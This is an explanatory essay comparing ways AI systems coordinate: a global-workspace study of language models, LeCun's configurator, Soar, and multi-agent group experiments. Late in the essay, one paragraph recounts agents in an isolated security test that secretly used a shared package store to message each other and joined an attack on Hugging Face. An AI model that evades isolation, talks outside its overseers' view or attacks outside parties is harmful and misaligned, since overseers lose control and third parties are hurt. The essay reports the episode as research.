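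In a global workspace, many parts of the system should be able to use the same information. To test this, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across sixteen kinds of question, though, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in a way the lens can't detect.

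Much of what a model does does not seem to need the J-space. After researchers swapped a model's "Spanish" pattern for "French", it identified the language of a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people control their breathing without noticing but can describe a plan to go shopping.

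Suppressing the strongest patterns throughout the middle layers also affected some tasks much more than others. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Its score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

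### What the store does for coordination

These results are good evidence that such models combine information. If a household assistant built on one of them had worked out that the child had a sore throat, it could use that fact when choosing a recipe, even if no engineer had connected the two.

There is less evidence about selection. In one experiment, the model saw a record of choices between A and B and a report that the latest choice had made it happy or sad, then had to decide whether to repeat that choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space before it answered, and swapping them reversed its decision. So the J-space can hold the selected plan, but the selection may happen elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

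There is even less evidence of arbitration. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then asked again, but wrote the start of the answer themselves, choosing the option the model had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the J-space, which was a sign of the conflict, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had imposed. However, this may not be a fair test of arbitration, because the researchers had already made the decision for the model.

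The J-space also has limited capacity. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, though many of them are closely related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. It could keep two concepts active while copying out a sentence, but had difficulty keeping one active while doing a sum with several steps. If this limit is general, a model may have to select which concepts to keep active even when it has plenty of computing power.

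Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that it produces a list of words without the relations between them. If the list contained "child", "phone" and "wait", an engineer couldn't tell whether the child or the phone should wait. Gurnee and colleagues also haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules, as global workspace theory says the brain does.

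Anthropic was studying its own models, but it published comments from outside experts with the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, were enthusiastic. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues also describe an important difference from the theory. They expect the brain to have neurons specialised for the workspace, whereas in the model the same units carry both the J-space and everything else, so no separate part of the model is the workspace.

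In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that the model can use some of its representations unusually widely, but they aren't convinced that these form a single stream. The model might use some for arithmetic and others for fiction, with little contact between them. They also doubt that such a stream would coordinate a model as the theory describes, because the model may consist of many overlapping circuits, with no distinct modules to coordinate.

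Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reported in his commentary that he had reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. On some of the questions he tried, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so the sceptic's explanation may hold for those. Nanda prefers to call the J-space a working memory, and notes that the lens identifies what the model is storing but reveals little about how the model computes it.

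I think a notice board in a shared kitchen is still the right comparison for the J-space. It helps information pass between other parts of the model, and nobody has found anything in it that controls them.

### A part that sets up the others

Some researchers would rather build a coordinator deliberately. Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine with separate modules for perceiving its surroundings, remembering recent events, proposing actions, predicting their results, and scoring how bad those results would be. The configurator mentioned earlier adjusts these modules to suit the task. If the child started coughing, it would set the perception module to track the sound of her breathing, the prediction module to work out the effects of medicine, and the scoring module to weigh her discomfort more heavily than lumps in the sauce.

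LeCun thought a machine should have one adjustable module for prediction, because knowledge about how objects fall or how people react is useful in many tasks, and separate modules would each have to learn it. But a single module can be set up for only one demanding task at a time, so he wanted a central part to determine which task gets it. He suggested that people may find it hard to concentrate on two things at once for the same reason. His argument resembles the one for a central switch in the brain and has the same weakness, since the tasks could instead compete for the module directly.

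LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into smaller goals, which is a large part of its job. Later work concentrated on prediction. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data. The researchers gave it a picture of the result they wanted, and it chose the movements whose predicted outcome came closest to the picture. When the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the researchers did the configurator's job themselves by dividing the task into stages and giving the model a picture for each one.

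A much older program, Soar, does have a working coordinator. Allen Newell, who co-wrote the 1958 chess paper, began developing it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. Soar's knowledge consists mainly of if-then rules. Soar might run as follows in the parent's kitchen.

1. All the rules that match the situation apply at once. One proposes stirring the sauce, and another proposes taking the child's temperature.
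2. Other rules express preferences, such as that a fever check is better than stirring.
3. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one action.
4. If the preferences don't settle the matter, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It makes choosing between the two actions a new problem, and works on it with the same rules and the same procedure.
5. When it finds an answer, it can store a new rule, so that it won't reach the same impasse again.

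Soar's selection procedure is central, but a clerk could carry it out. When Soar gets stuck on a choice, it treats the choice as another problem to solve. There is no wiser coordinator to decide for it, so it avoids the problem of the little person in the head. However, some rule still has to imply that the child matters more than the sauce. A program based on Soar that flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise in 1997 relied on thousands of rules that engineers had written by hand.

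Language models can now supply much of that knowledge themselves. In 2025 Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad described a planner in which a language model plays several roles based on functions of the prefrontal cortex. In one role it proposes actions, in another it checks whether they break the rules, and in others it predicts their results or divides a goal into stages. An "orchestrator" decides when each stage is complete. The planner did much better than the same model alone on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. This is some evidence for purpose-built parts, but the orchestrator was only one of them, and each puzzle had only one goal.

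### With and without a leader

Groups of AI agents offer a more direct test, because experimenters can keep the agents the same and change only how they work together. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues published such a comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The main arrangements were:

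- a single agent
- independent agents, which work separately before the system pools their answers
- a decentralised group, whose members discuss the task with one another
- a centrally led group, in which a lead agent divides the work and assembles the results

Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same tools and a similar budget of text, so that a group couldn't score higher just by doing more work. The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, the centrally led group scored about 81% higher than a single agent, and the decentralised group about 75% higher. In searching the web for hard-to-find facts, the decentralised group gained 9.2% and the centrally led group only 0.2%.

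On a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A player has to make planks before sticks and sticks before a pickaxe, so each step depends on the one before. Agents that divide such a task can do little in parallel, and they use part of their budget explaining things to one another.

A lead agent helped contain mistakes. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for the centrally led group. No other agent checks independent agents' work, whereas a lead agent can catch disagreements between reports before combining them.

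This is some of the best evidence on whether a group needs a leader. A group without one nearly matched the centrally led group on one task and beat it on another, so a leader is sometimes useful for this kind of work but clearly not necessary. The comparison is weaker evidence about the parent's evening, because each task had a single measure of success and no agent had to give up one goal for another.

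Other studies, though not replications, also suggest that AI agents work together badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites findings that groups of language models fail on 41–87% of tasks in some tests, because agents work at cross purposes, lose information when they hand work over, or don't check it properly. It also cites two 2026 studies in which adding agents improved results about half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that agents in training easily end up working separately instead of dividing the labour.

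Anthropic's June 2025 account of its own research system is more favourable to a lead agent. The lead agent plans an investigation, sends several subagents to search for different things, and writes up what they find. Anthropic reported that a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test.

Anthropic also reported that groups of agents use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. It found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web research, so a good part of the 90.2% gain may come from extra reading. Without a comparison at equal token use, it's impossible to tell how much the lead agent contributed.

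Anthropic reported that early versions of its system delegated badly. Some created fifty subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent gave only a vague instruction to research the shortage of computer chips, one subagent investigated the car industry's problems in 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Delegation improved partly because engineers added guidelines to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one subagent to look up a fact and more than ten for complex research, so some of the lead agent's skill at dividing work came from people.

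Agents can also organise themselves when nobody wants them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on computer security tasks and had supposedly isolated them from one another. As Imas and colleagues recount, the agents found a store of software packages they could all access and used it as a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had appointed a lead agent, though some may have led others informally. The episode is evidence that a large group of agents can share information and act together without an appointed leader, but not that the group will pursue the right goal. These agents were misled by their shared beliefs about how the test was graded.

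### The least productive worker

*Organizing Intelligence* also contains a theoretical model of what a coordinator can add to a group. The model scores each worker on coordination as well as on coding and writing. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier developed a formula for intelligence with Hutter that doesn't single out coordination in this way.

| Worker | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
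|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

In the model's main example, a team of *m* people produces this much per person:

output per person = L × e<sup>1.75m/(1+m)</sup> × (1 + m)<sup>c−1</sup>.

L, the team's skill at the work, is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores. The next term is the benefit of dividing the work more finely, which levels off as the team grows. The last term is the burden of dealing with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the team's average coordination score, c, approaches 1.

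A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 in both skills, so L is 5. Each person produces 13.8 units, and two such teams produce 165.3. A coordinator working alone would produce only about 2.3 units, compared with 3.6 for a coder or a writer. Adding a coordinator to each team lowers L to 4.43 but raises average coordination from 0.75 to 0.78. Output per person falls to 13.0, but each team now has seven people, and the total rises to 182.0. Each coordinator therefore adds about 8.4 units, more than any of these workers could produce alone.

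We can also use the formula to estimate how much of this increase comes from coordination. If each newcomer were just as bad at coding and writing but had an ordinary coordination score of 0.75, the total would rise to about 170.5. So roughly 5 of the extra 16.7 units come from having an extra member on each team, and the rest come from the newcomers' skill at coordination. Coordinators are worth adding in this example, but adding a coder to one team and a writer to the other would raise the total more, to about 189.9.

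Coordination matters more as teams grow. If c measures how well a team coordinates, the best team size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which is 6 when c is 0.75 and 34 when c is 0.95. If c rises above 1, a bigger team always produces more per person. Imas and colleagues think AI agents might eventually coordinate that well, because copies of one model can share their complete working notes and needn't have careers of their own to protect, but they treat this as an open question.

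All these numbers come from assumptions, not observations of real teams. Imas and colleagues chose the scores to make the example clear, and they admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. The example also assumes that everyone works on the same product, so the coordinator never has to choose between products.

For the question of a central coordinator, the model's most important assumption is that only the team's average coordination score matters. The rise from 0.75 to 0.78 would help just as much whether it came from one good manager or from every member getting slightly better at working with the others. Because the model doesn't include any hierarchy, it supports the claim that coordination is valuable but gives no evidence on whether one member should be in charge of it.

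### General ability from limited systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence might not have to exist in any one machine. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything, although no part of it would have broad goals of its own.

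Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived a similar idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent. Specialists are cheaper to run than one system that does everything, so companies have a reason to connect them. For example, to produce a report that none could write alone, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, and a third analyse them.

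One objection is that dividing work well takes general ability. Suppose the parent asks a collection of services to "get us through this evening". Something has to work out that this requires soup, a thermometer and an excuse for the employer, and that the choice of soup depends on how the child's throat feels. A system that can do this for any request already seems to have much of the breadth that the collection was supposed to make unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues' own example includes an orchestrator that assigns the jobs and compiles the report.

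Drexler could reply that planning is also a service. Several systems could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose which plan to use. This is a sensible way to keep people in control, but it relies on people, who already have general intelligence, to arbitrate.

A stronger reply is that nobody needs to divide the whole job. In a market, a baker buys flour from a miller, who buys grain from farmers the baker has never met, and the town gets its bread without anyone planning the whole chain. Agents could pass on whatever they can't do themselves. But each agent would have to recognise what it can't do and find another that can, which bakers and millers do with a great deal of general intelligence. This is Fodor's problem of getting situations to the right modules.

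I think the objection is right that the breadth has to come from somewhere, but that doesn't mean one member of the group must have it all. A lead agent can be poor at cooking and diagnosis as long as it knows when to call on agents that are good at them, and several agents could even split that knowledge between them. The comparisons of agent groups can't show whether one member needs the full breadth, because every agent in them, including the subagents, is a general-purpose language model.
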